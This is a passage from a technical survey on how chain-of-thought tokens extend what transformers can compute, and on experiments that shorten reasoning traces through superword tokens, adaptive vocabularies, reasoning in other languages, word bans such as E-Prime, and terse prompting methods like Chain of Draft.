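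In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so this reasoning text serves as its memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the transformer finds the symbol the machine is currently reading. The transformer adds up all past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol it wrote then.

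In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens, and doing so takes roughly t² + n² steps because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. The transformer therefore can't solve problems that require a Turing machine to take substantially more steps than that.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Li and colleagues, gives a similar result for circuits. With T reasoning tokens, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, even if the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real models do.

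Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions are more idealised. Their transformers store numbers with about log n bits for a text of n tokens, which is enough to number every position. Each attention head divides its attention equally among only the best-matching positions, and the network rescales its vectors in a slightly non-standard way. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the last two assumptions.

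Merrill and Sabharwal allowed that a logarithmic number of tokens might help a little, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter result that puts such transformers back in TC⁰. This is because there are few enough short texts to try them all. For example, ten tokens from a two-symbol vocabulary make 1,024 possible texts. A wide enough circuit can test all of them at once, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written at that point, and keep the text that passes.

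This theorem means much less for a real vocabulary. Ten tokens from Qwen's 151,669-token vocabulary can form more than 10⁵¹ texts. In the theorem, this number counts as manageable because it grows only as a power of n for a fixed vocabulary, but no actual network could do the work of such a circuit.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that a large enough increase in reasoning tokens always lets a transformer solve more problems. The basic argument compares t tokens with t³, where t is at least the input length n. A Turing machine needs only about t² steps to solve any problem that a transformer can solve with t tokens. A theorem from 1965 implies that some problems take a Turing machine more than about t² steps but no more than t³, and a transformer can solve those with t³ tokens. Le and colleagues reduced the larger token count from t³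 to t raised to any power above 1, such as t^1.01. Their method doesn't work for fewer than n tokens.

The best lower bounds for particular problems apply to a weaker kind of transformer, in which each attention head reads only one position at a time. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the minimum number of reasoning tokens for several tasks, to within a logarithmic factor. According to the summary of these results in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones all need a number of tokens that grows at least linearly with the input length. Deciding whether one point can reach another in a network of one-way links without loops needs a number proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

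Ordinary attention can count by averaging over many positions, so a transformer can in principle solve parity, the problem of deciding whether a count is even or odd, in a single pass. But Amiri and colleagues point to experiments suggesting that transformers need written steps for both parity and multiplication. The weaker theoretical model, which lacks this averaging, may therefore better describe how real transformers behave.

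### The assumption behind the limit

The claim that one pass can't track cups through arbitrarily long lists of shuffles depends on an unproved conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth may grow as log n. Combining shuffles in pairs is one such computation. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth, could track five objects through lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

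Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but He and colleagues described the question as open in September 2026. Widely held conjectures can turn out to be false, as the exponential-time hypothesis did. This 1999 hypothesis, which many other results assumed, held that solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The proof does not directly affect whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but it is a reason to keep track of which theorems depend on a conjecture.

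Some problems need written reasoning whether or not the conjecture is true. A Turing machine can simulate a single pass of a fixed-size transformer in roughly n² steps, so a single pass can't solve problems that take longer than that. This argument doesn't show that tracking the cups needs written reasoning, because an ordinary computer can do it in time proportional to n.

If a transformer stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, its single pass falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack majority gates. Such circuits provably can't compute parity, and on long random strings they do barely better than guessing. By Li and colleagues' theorem, a transformer can compute parity if the number of reasoning tokens grows linearly with the length of the string.

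### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens, also called pause tokens, are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. Each token adds a forward pass, so filler tokens test whether the extra computation helps even when the tokens carry no meaning. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman studied them in 2024 in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, and later experiments use them as a baseline.

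Filler can help because every position in the text has its own vectors, which give the model room for calculation. Suppose a model has to decide whether a group of 40 people includes three who all know each other. There are 9,880 possible trios, and they can be checked in parallel because no check depends on the result of another. If 9,880 filler dots followed the question, each dot's position could check one trio, and the next layer could look for any trio that passed.

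London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that pause tokens let transformers whose vectors have few entries compute more functions. If such a transformer also stores numbers with limited precision, it can compute only part of AC⁰ without pause tokens, but all of AC⁰ with enough of them. If the precision grows as log n, pause tokens bring the transformer up to TC⁰. London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, which the models learned with pause tokens and apparently couldn't learn without them.

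*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), by Merrill and Sabharwal, proved that transformers with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a power of n. Pfau and colleagues had left this question open. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results barely depend on the type of attention or the size of the vectors, though precision still matters. Filler therefore can't replace the written orders of the cups on lists of every length, unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

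Any word that was certain in advance works like a filler dot, adding room for parallel computation but no serial steps. The idea that every word lets the model do more computation is therefore partly right, and deleting empty words could reduce accuracy on problems with many independent parts. Dots would restore that room faster, because the software can insert them all at once and the network can process them in parallel, like a prompt.

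Serial steps don't have to come from tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also considered transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. If the number of repeats grows as log n, these transformers can solve every problem in NC¹, including the cups problem. The same number of reasoning tokens isn't enough, assuming the conjecture, because a token carries only a few bits back to the bottom layer, while a repeat passes on the vectors at every position. Continuous thoughts, which feed back a vector instead of a token, also carry more information per step. He and colleagues note that this can reduce the number of steps a problem needs, but on a serial problem the number still has to grow with the input.

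### From what a model could compute to what training finds

A theorem about growth reveals little about constant factors. Tracking the cups takes a linear number of tokens whether the model writes 1 token per shuffle or 18, so the theory neither guarantees nor rules out the kind of saving that a denser vocabulary offers. For the cups, n tokens are enough and a logarithmic number is too few (if the conjecture holds), but the theorems above don't determine where the minimum lies between them.

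The same goes for the number of layers. Combining a million shuffles in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers. So in principle a large model could track the cups through any list it is likely to be given in a single pass. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume a fixed number of layers and a list that can grow without limit. The obstacle in practice seems to be that training doesn't find the method.

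He and colleagues found several gaps of this kind. They trained some small models to write down the order of the objects after every shuffle, and others to do so only after every few shuffles. Only the models that wrote down every order did better than guessing, even though a four-layer model can combine about 30 shuffles in one pass and so should have been able to skip a few.

They also gave the problem to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full reasoning, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no model scored above 7.5%. A method that works for any length needs only one line per rotation, but each line requires looking up the right entry in a long prompt, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong. Without reasoning, no model scored above 3%, even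 with four rotations.

A model can also write more reasoning than it needs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses training that rewards only the final answer, using the task of finding the end of a chain of linked points from a given point on it. Such training can lead a transformer to follow the links one by one, but only with suitable training examples. Direct and roundabout reasoning can both earn a high reward, so the length of a trained model's reasoning is poor evidence of how many steps the problem requires.

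## Experiments with larger and denser token vocabularies

In theory, a model could merge predictable phrases into single tokens without losing any step its reasoning depends on. The experiments mostly support this for stock phrases, but the savings are modest, and merging digits noticeably hurts performance.

### What a larger vocabulary costs

Every token added to the vocabulary increases the computation in each forward pass. At the end of a pass, the network scores every token in the vocabulary against its final vector. In a model of width 4,096, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, each token needs 4,096 output weights, and the network uses all of them on every pass.

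Expanding the vocabulary from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens therefore adds 128,000 × 4,096 ≈ 0.52 billion output weights. If the model had 8 billion weights before, a pass takes about 6.6% more computation. To offset this, the same text has to fit into about 6% fewer tokens (1/1.066 ≈ 94%). The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger model with plausible widths.

| Model size | Width | Added output weights | Token saving needed to break even |
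|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.26 billion | 21% |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 0.52 billion | 6% |
| 70 billion | 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |

This count leaves out attention, which gets cheaper as the text gets shorter, so the true thresholds are probably a little lower.

Adding more ordinary tokens soon stops producing such savings, because they can't extend past the end of a word. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) measured how much English text each token covers. With 200,000 ordinary tokens, the average was 4.45 bytes, where a byte is one letter or space. A vocabulary containing every word in the sample would reach only 4.68 bytes, which means 5% fewer tokens. Doubling the 200,000-token vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model would have to reduce the number of tokens by about 9% to be worthwhile, so by this measure ordinary tokens could never save enough to justify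 it.

### Common words gain and rare words lose

A larger vocabulary may still be worthwhile if it makes the model more accurate. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained otherwise identical models with vocabularies of 24,000, 49,000, 98,000 and 196,000 tokens. The main models had 85 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, and were trained on about 40 billion characters of educational web pages. Kim then measured each model's loss on new text. The loss on a word is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

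The 2,500 most common words make up about 74% of this text. Nearly all of them already had their own token in the smallest vocabulary, so the extra tokens went to rarer words. Yet the models got better at the common words and worse at the rarest. The table converts Kim's figures to bits per word and shows the change from the smallest vocabulary to the largest.

| Model and training text | 2,500 commonest words | 20,000 rarest words | All words |
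|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | −0.14 | +3.20 | −0.06 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | −0.15 | +2.29 | −0.07 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | −0.14 | +4.43 | −0.15 |

An increase of 3.2 bits means that the model assigned the correct rare word about a ninth of its previous probability. The overall loss still fell because common words occur far more often. Average accuracy on standard tests also rose, and Kim attributes this to the same common words making up most of those tests.

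The damage to rare words matters for anyone who wants to invent a denser language, since every word of an invented language starts out rare. Tripling the training text reduced the damage, which suggests that the models had seen the rare tokens too few times. Kim also compared existing models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the larger models predicted common words better without getting worse at rare ones.

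### Reading in phrases, writing in ordinary tokens

Almost all the computation that a large vocabulary requires is on the output side. On the input side, the network only looks up each token's vector in a table, so a longer table takes more memory but hardly any more calculation. The models in *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combine an ordinary output vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens with an input vocabulary of up to 12.8 million entries. At each position, the network adds together a vector for the latest token, one for the latest two tokens and one for the latest three. About ten billion pairs are possible, so many have to share an entry.

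Each roughly tenfold increase in the input vocabulary lowered training loss by about the same amount. With the largest input vocabulary, a model with 400 million parameters reached the same loss as an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters after both had trained on 400 billion tokens. An input vocabulary of 10 million entries slowed training by less than 5%.

These models write as many tokens as before, so the method saves computation only by letting a smaller model match a larger one. Writing in larger units seems harder than reading in them. Huang and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with three letters. Training models to predict the next three letters together instead of one improved the larger models but made the smaller ones worse, whereas reading three letters at a time helped models of every size. To produce shorter reasoning traces, a model has to write the dense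 tokens as well as read them.

### Tokens that cross spaces

SuperBPE fills part of the vocabulary with superword tokens, which can span more than one word. It starts as ordinary byte-pair encoding and merges only within words until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, say 180,000. Then it allows merges across spaces, so the last 20,000 entries can be phrases such as "by the way". Allowing these merges from the start would waste many entries on the end of one word joined to the beginning of the next. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with ordinary byte-pair encoding and 7 with SuperBPE.

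Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens and the same training compute. The baseline was trained on about 330 billion tokens. In the table, "compressed size" is the number of tokens multiplied by the average information per token, estimated from token frequencies alone. Kim later calculated it for the same tokenizers on another sample of text.

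| Vocabulary size when merges start to cross spaces | Bytes per token | Tokens saved | Compressed size (billion bytes) | Average accuracy on 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary tokens) | 4.46 | – | 10.21 | 39.8% |
| 180,000 | 6.09 | 27% | 10.03 | 43.8% |
| 160,000 | 6.33 | 30% | 10.05 | 43.4% |
| 80,000 | 6.63 | 33% | 10.10 | 42.9% |

All three superword models beat the baseline, but the one with the densest tokens improved the least. Accuracy correlates more closely with Kim's measure than with bytes per token, although four tokenizers are too few to confirm this.

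The 4-point gain comes almost entirely from multiple-choice tests, where the best superword model was ahead by nearly 10 points on average. On the 18 tests that required the model to write an answer, the average gain was only about 0.3 points. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 6.4% to 6.7%, and the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 15.9% to 13.4%. These models were too weak at mathematics and programming for the results to show much about reasoning.

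The superword model was also trained on about 41% more text, because its tokens each covered more text and both models used the same training compute. This is an advantage of dense tokens, but the extra text makes it hard to tell whether the tokens themselves helped. The two models were almost equal at text prediction, with 0.7465 bits per byte for ordinary tokens and 0.7482 for superwords. The safest conclusion is that an 8-billion-parameter model can write text about as well with 27% fewer tokens.

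Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) developed BoundlessBPE at about the same time and described it in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*. It lets two neighbouring words merge as soon as each is a single token, if the pair is frequent enough, rather than waiting for a fixed switching point. It also deletes fragments that are no longer useful, such as "ween" once "between" exists. With vocabularies of 40,960 to 131,072 tokens, it fitted at least 19.7% more bytes into each token than ordinary tokenizers, which means about 16% fewer tokens for the same text. Schmidt and colleagues say it is unclear how such compression affects a model's accuracy.

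Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, found that a two-stage version of BoundlessBPE produces nearly the same tokens as SuperBPE. They also made building either vocabulary over 600 times faster, so it now takes about ten minutes on a gigabyte of text. Building the vocabulary is therefore no longer an obstacle, but a company still has to train or adapt a model to use it.

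### Tokens built during use

A fixed vocabulary can't be tailored to the phrases that a particular document repeats. *zip2zip* (2025) describes a model that adds tokens as it processes text, using the Lempel-Ziv-Welch method from file compression. In "to be or not to be", the method stores each new pair of neighbouring words as a token ("to be", "be or", "or not", "not to"). The second "to be" then needs only one token, so the six words take five tokens. The saving grows as the text repeats itself.

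The model has never seen these new tokens in training, so a small extra network computes each one's vector from the vectors of its parts. Adapting Phi-3 models with about 4 billion and 14 billion parameters took only 100 million tokens of further training. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, the average token grew from 4.1 to 6.3 bytes in code and from 4.6 to 5.4 bytes in web text.

The paper's summary gives a 20 to 60% reduction in length, but that range seems to be the increase in bytes per token. If each token covers 60% more text, the number of tokens falls by about 38%, which is consistent with the "up to 40%" in *zip2zip++* (Geng, Gentilini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group.

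The later paper also shows how much accuracy the original method lost. Geng and colleagues gave three versions of each model the same further training: one with ordinary tokens, one with the original method and one with their improved version.

| Test | Parameters | Ordinary tokens | zip2zip | zip2zip++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.8 billion | 75% | 36% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 14 billion | 70% | 51% | 69% |
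| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 3.8 billion | 36% | 15% | 24% |
| MATH-500 | 14 billion | 39% | 22% | 30% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3.8 billion | 58% | 26% | 32% |
| HumanEval | 14 billion | 57% | 36% | 31% |

Most of the recovery on GSM8K came when the smaller model stopped merging digits, which raised its score from 36% to 61%. Three changes to the network added the other 7 points. This fits the theory that a model can safely merge text it could have predicted, but not text that later steps need to use. The digits of an intermediate result are seldom predictable from common patterns, and the next calculation depends on each one. Program code probably contains many short strings with the same properties, and accuracy on code remains far below the baseline.

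Further training on compressed text didn't fix the problem. After another 200 billion tokens, the smaller model predicted text better, but its GSM8K score fell from 68% to 64%.

Tokens built during use also give the model several ways to write the same text. Once "to be" is in the vocabulary, the model can write the phrase as one token or two, and the phrase's probability is split between the two versions. Counting every valid version removes a sixth to a third of the original method's apparent disadvantage at predicting text. The rest is either a real loss or not yet explained.

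### Shorthand for common reasoning phrases

Zhao and colleagues applied superword tokens to reasoning traces in particular. They used three models trained to reason at length: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Their starting point was the conditional entropy of each token given the text before it:

H(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) = −Σ P(v | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) log₂ P(v | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

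The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In QwQ-32B's traces, tokens inside recurring phrases had lower entropy than the rest, particularly in long phrases. From this, Zhao and colleagues derived a ceiling on the possible saving:

Δ = ρ × (1 − h / log₂ V)

ρ is the share of tokens that belong to a recurring phrase, h is their average entropy and V is the vocabulary size. Recurring phrases covered 15.2% of tokens, and the entropy of those tokens averaged about 6% of the 17.2 bits a token could carry, so the ceiling is 0.152 × 0.94 ≈ 14.3%.

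The researchers collected traces from each model and added the 250 most frequent phrases that passed a filter to that model's vocabulary as new tokens. Typical phrases were "Let's check", "Wait, if" and "But maybe". Each new token's vector started as the average of its parts' vectors. The researchers then trained the token vectors and four of the network's layers on traces rewritten with the new tokens. As a control, they trained each model on the same traces without the new tokens.

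The control shortened the traces by an average of only 0.47%. The new tokens shortened them by 8.1% on average over five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Tokens per trace before | Tokens per trace after | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10,046 | 9,379 | −6.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11,638 | 10,910 | −6.3% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 6,541 | 5,789 | −11.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |

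Time per problem fell by about 10.5% on average, though the Llama model's time fell by much less than its token count. The researchers judged 9 of the 15 reductions in length statistically significant, but they assumed the spread of the differences instead of measuring it, so those tests are approximate.

They compared accuracy with an equivalence test, which is stricter than failing to find a difference. They calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and declared the two versions equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero. Three of the 15 combinations of model and problem set passed, 11 were inconclusive, and one was clearly worse.

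| Example | Change in accuracy | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B on MATH-500 | −0.1 points | −1.0 to +0.8 | Equivalent |
| Llama 70B on AIME 2025 | −1.1 points | −11.2 to +9.0 | Inconclusive |
| Llama 70B on MATH-500 | −3.3 points | −5.4 to −1.2 | Worse |

The averages in the earlier table are encouraging, but AIME, an American math competition, has only 30 problems a year, too few to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy.

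Zhao and colleagues could not explain the one clear loss, a drop in the Llama model's score on MATH-500. Most of the drop seems to come from the extra training rather than from the new tokens. The model scored 78.1% before any further training, 75.2% after control training without the new tokens, and 74.8% after training with them.

### Why readable shorthand saves so little

The ceiling of 14.3% is too high because the formula counts every token in a phrase, while replacing the phrase with a single token removes only the second and later ones. Those tokens made up 8.2% of QwQ-32B's traces. Replacing the 250 phrases with single tokens in a sample of existing traces shortened the traces by 7.6%. An average saving of 8.1% is therefore about the most this vocabulary can save.

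The deeper reason is that a fixed vocabulary can only hold strings that recur across many problems, and predictable text may not recur. Outside the phrases, entropy still averaged only 1.27 bits per token, far below the maximum of 17.2, but much of that predictability probably comes from the problem at hand. For example, a model copying an equation from the line above is nearly certain of each symbol, yet the equation may never occur in another trace.

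The saving was also modest partly because the filter rejected frequent but uninformative strings such as "is the" and "of the". The researchers wanted tokens that stand for recognisable moves in reasoning. With a looser filter and 561 new tokens, existing traces shrank by 11.8%, but QwQ-32B's new traces were only 8.5% shorter than the control's, and its accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

Without a filter, existing traces shrank by 17.7%, but the model's own traces became 25% longer early in training, and its accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The researchers attribute this to the same text being expressible in different tokens. For example, a space followed by a zero could be one token or two, and the model never came to use one form consistently.

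Merging is lossless because the tokens can be turned back into the same text, but a model using merged tokens may not write the same text as before. When the researchers used a lighter form of training that adjusts only small add-on matrices, the models used the new tokens just as often but their traces got no shorter, so they must have been writing more text. The Llama model's traces on the AIME problems shrank by 17%. If its merged phrases averaged a little over two tokens, as QwQ-32B's did, merging alone would have shortened them by only about 12%, so the model probably also wrote less text.

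Pruning words or steps from the trace reportedly saves 20 to 73%, but it changes the reasoning. Merging leaves a complete trace that a developer can read, and its 8% saving requires little further effort after training.

### Compressing text almost to the limit

General-purpose compression can get much closer to the limit of log₂ V bits per token. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) tested whether a model can learn from compressed text. One model, the compressor, predicts each byte of ordinary text, and arithmetic coding uses its predictions to encode the text as a string of bits. A second model then trains on those bits, cut into tokens of equal length.

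Arithmetic coding represents a text as a range of numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a language has two letters, *a* with probability ¾ and *b* with probability ¼. Writing *a* keeps the lower three quarters of the current range, and writing *b* keeps the upper quarter. At the end, the coder writes the shortest binary fraction that identifies the range. More likely letters shrink the range less, so they take fewer bits.

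| Text | Final range | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.5625 to 0.75 | 101 |
| bb | 0.9375 to 1 | 1111 |
| aab | 0.4219 to 0.5625 | 0111 |

All three texts end in *b*, but no group of bits stands for *b*, because the effect of *b* on the bits depends on everything before it. An ordinary token always covers the same string, so a model can learn how that string is used from thousands of examples, whereas here the same word produces different bits almost every time.

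The paper found that a model can't readily learn from text compressed this way, and it considers two possible reasons. The model may be unable to reproduce the compressor's probabilities, or it may be unable to track the coder's current range. Tracking the range is like tracking the shuffled cups, because each update depends on the one before.

A more general obstacle is that a perfect compressor removes every pattern, so its output looks like a series of fair coin flips. Language models learn from patterns, so they can't learn from tokens that carry the maximum number of bits unless they first undo the compression.

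Equal-information windows compress text somewhat less so that models can learn from it. The coder restarts after writing a set number of bits, such as 16, or two 8-bit tokens. Each window can then be decoded on its own, so the model no longer has to track the coder's range over long distances. According to Kim's summary, models trained on neurally compressed text do better than models that read single bytes, but worse than models with ordinary tokens. Restarting thus makes the code behave more like a vocabulary, which recovers some of the learnability lost in compression.

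### Merged tokens and ambiguity

Merging strings into single tokens changes neither the wording nor its ambiguity. The drop in token count is therefore not evidence that an unambiguous language would be shorter, or that an ambiguous one is more efficient.

Superword tokens can, however, reduce the number of forward passes needed to be exact. If "baseball bat" is common enough to get its own token, generating it takes one forward pass, the same as the ambiguous "bat". Likewise, "each of" in "5 computers to each of 4 rooms" could be a single token. This works only for clarifications that people already write often, because a tokenizer merges frequent sequences whether or not they make the meaning clearer.

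## Experiments with other languages, banned words and terse prompts

A model can also save tokens without any new vocabulary, by reasoning in another language, avoiding certain words or leaving out grammar. This usually takes only an instruction in the prompt. In these experiments, large models could leave out most English grammar when solving school maths problems with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, and there was only a small saving in a test with a coding agent.

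### Reasoning in other languages

In *EfficientXLang*, Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra (2025) tested whether English is the most efficient language for a model to reason in. They gave maths problems to DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B, with instructions in English to reason in one of seven other languages and give the final answer in English. Each model attempted every problem 16 times.

The table shows R1's results on the easiest and hardest of the four problem sets. Accuracy is the average over all attempts in the requested language.

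| Language | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Tokens saved, AIME 2025 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 75% | – | 66% |
| Russian | 37% | 74% | 13% | 60% |
| Spanish | 33% | 74% | 37% | 55% |
| Chinese | 18% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| Arabic | 27% | 74% | 37% | 53% |
| Turkish | 6% | 74% | 32% | 50% |
| Hindi | 18% | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Korean | 38% | 74% | 48% | 46% |

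On MATH-500, every other language used fewer tokens than English with almost no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2025, every other language did worse than English, and Korean, which saved the most tokens, lost 20 points. Other languages don't always save tokens. On AIME 2024, R1 used 14% more tokens in Hindi than in English and 11% more in Turkish.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that languages other than English can save 20 to 40% of tokens without reducing accuracy. But their main score is lenient because it counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct and in the requested language. On AIME 2025, R1 did only about 2% worse in Spanish than in English by that score, while its accuracy per attempt fell from 66% to 55%.

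In the Korean test, QwQ-32B wrote only 6% of its traces in Korean, so we can learn almost nothing about the language from the apparent 90% saving in tokens. Qwen3 probably had the best result, in Russian. It used Russian in nearly every attempt, wrote 36% fewer tokens than in English and solved 89% of problems by the lenient score, the same as in English.

### Why the traces were shorter

Writing in a compact script such as Chinese takes fewer characters but does not necessarily save tokens, because a tokenizer built from a mostly English sample gives English the longest tokens. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how many bytes each token covers for 80 models. With the median model, a token covered 4.17 bytes of English encyclopedia text and 3.38 bytes of encyclopedia text in other languages.

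An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. Suppose a sentence has 100 letters in English and 30 characters in Chinese. At averages of 4.17 bytes per token for English and 3.38 for Chinese, the English version takes 100 / 4.17 ≈ 24 tokens and the Chinese version takes 90 / 3.38 ≈ 27. The result depends on the model's tokenizer, and the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek and Qwen presumably built theirs from samples with more Chinese.

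To test whether the savings came from the languages themselves, Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the traces into English. The translations were still shorter than the traces the models had written in English. GPT-4o may have condensed some traces as it translated, and the comparison covers only problems a model solved in both languages. Even so, the result suggests that the models wrote less, rather than the same content in denser tokens.

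In one example, Qwen3 was asked to simplify √242. Reasoning in English, it found the answer, squared it as a check, went over the factors again, tried starting from a different factor and confirmed the answer once more. Reasoning in Chinese, it factored 242 into 2 × 121, took the square root of 121 and stopped without checking. The extra checks were unnecessary here, but they might catch a mistake on a competition problem. That would explain why other languages did well on MATH-500 and badly on AIME.

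Human languages differ in density too, but people speak the denser ones more slowly. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 spoken languages and found that they all convey information at similar rates, averaging about 39 bits per second. A Vietnamese syllable carries more information than a Japanese one, but Japanese speakers produce more syllables per second. A language model doesn't slow down for denser tokens, so using a denser language would save time, provided the model reasoned equally well in it.

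### Banning the verb "to be"

E-Prime is English without any form of the verb "to be". That verb can express identity ("The capital is Paris"), a property ("The room is cold") or existence ("There is a problem"), so banning it is the closest available test of whether removing a word with many meanings changes how a model reasons.

In an earlier study, Rodney Jehu-Appiah found that E-Prime improved models' answers on causal and ethical questions but made them worse at classification. He thought this was because a model that can't use "is" has to spell out how things relate. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tested that explanation. He planned 15,600 trials, with six models each answering 130 questions four times under each of five instructions. One instruction banned 20 filler words, such as "very", "really" and "just".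 These words play no part in logic, so he predicted that banning them would have no effect.

The third column of the table gives his pooled accuracy. The last column averages the six models' scores so that each model counts equally.

| Instruction | Answers counted | Accuracy | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step (control) | 2,740 | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| The same, without "to be" | 1,469 | 86.7% | 84.1% |
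| The same, with advice on checking assumptions | 2,649 | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| The same, without "to have" | 2,601 | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| The same, without filler words | 2,460 | 89.7% | 89.3% |

Banning filler words such as "very" helped most. If E-Prime worked by making relations explicit, it should have helped more than that ban. The tasks E-Prime helped also varied between models. The average correlation between two models' patterns of gains and losses was 0.005, whereas the earlier study had found strong correlations.

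The result gives no sign that the many meanings of "is" hurt the models' performance, perhaps because context nearly always makes clear which one applies. But the experiment doesn't test ambiguity alone, because E-Prime also bans "is" where its meaning is obvious, and the verbs that replace it can have several meanings too.

Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any constraint helps by pushing a model out of its habitual phrasing, and that the filler ban does this with the least disruption. He proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. He also says that the less deeply each of the four instructions interferes with language, the more it helps, without exception. This is no longer true when each model counts equally, because the filler ban still helps most but the advice on checking assumptions helps less than E-Prime.

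The experiment has other weaknesses:

- **Filtering by compliance.** In 46% of E-Prime trials, the model used a form of "to be" in its first answer and had to try again. The analysis leaves those trials out, so the E-Prime score covers only the questions and models for which the rule was easy to follow.
- **Few questions.** The 130 questions are spread over seven tasks. The models already got more than 92% of the maths problems and syllogisms right without any ban, which left little room to improve. The largest gains came on ethical dilemmas, where the correct answer is debatable.
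- **Uneven results.** GPT-4o fell from 88.9% to 83.3% under E-Prime and GPT-4o mini from 84.0% to 79.3%, although the paper's discussion describes all six models as improving under constraints.
- **Older models.** The set included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may respond differently.

The E-Prime answers were 15 to 34% shorter than the control answers, depending on the task. Leaving out answers that broke the rule would shorten the average by itself, because longer answers have more chances to break it. The shorter answers therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that losing a versatile word makes text longer.

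### Terse reasoning by instruction

In 2025, Silei Xu and colleagues proposed Chain of Draft, a method of prompting a model to write at most about five words per reasoning step. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it cut GPT-4o's output from about 205 tokens to 44, while accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%.

Aytes, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Sketch-of-Thought*, adapt the shorthand to the question. A small classifier picks one of three styles, and the prompt shows the model a few examples in that style:

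- Chains of concepts, for general knowledge. To find the currency used in Seoul, the model writes "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won".
- Equations, for maths. To find the final speed of a car, it writes "vf = 15 + (2.5 × 10)".
- Expert abbreviations, for technical subjects. To check whether a heart treatment called MONA is safe for someone allergic to aspirin, it writes "Aspirin ∈ MONA".

They compared this with ordinary chain of thought on 15 sets of 150 questions each. With Qwen2.5-32B, the results were as follows.

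| Type of question | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, sketch | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 221 | 88 | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Common sense | 186 | 30 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Logic | 297 | 65 | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Combining several facts | 154 | 43 | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| Science | 212 | 31 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
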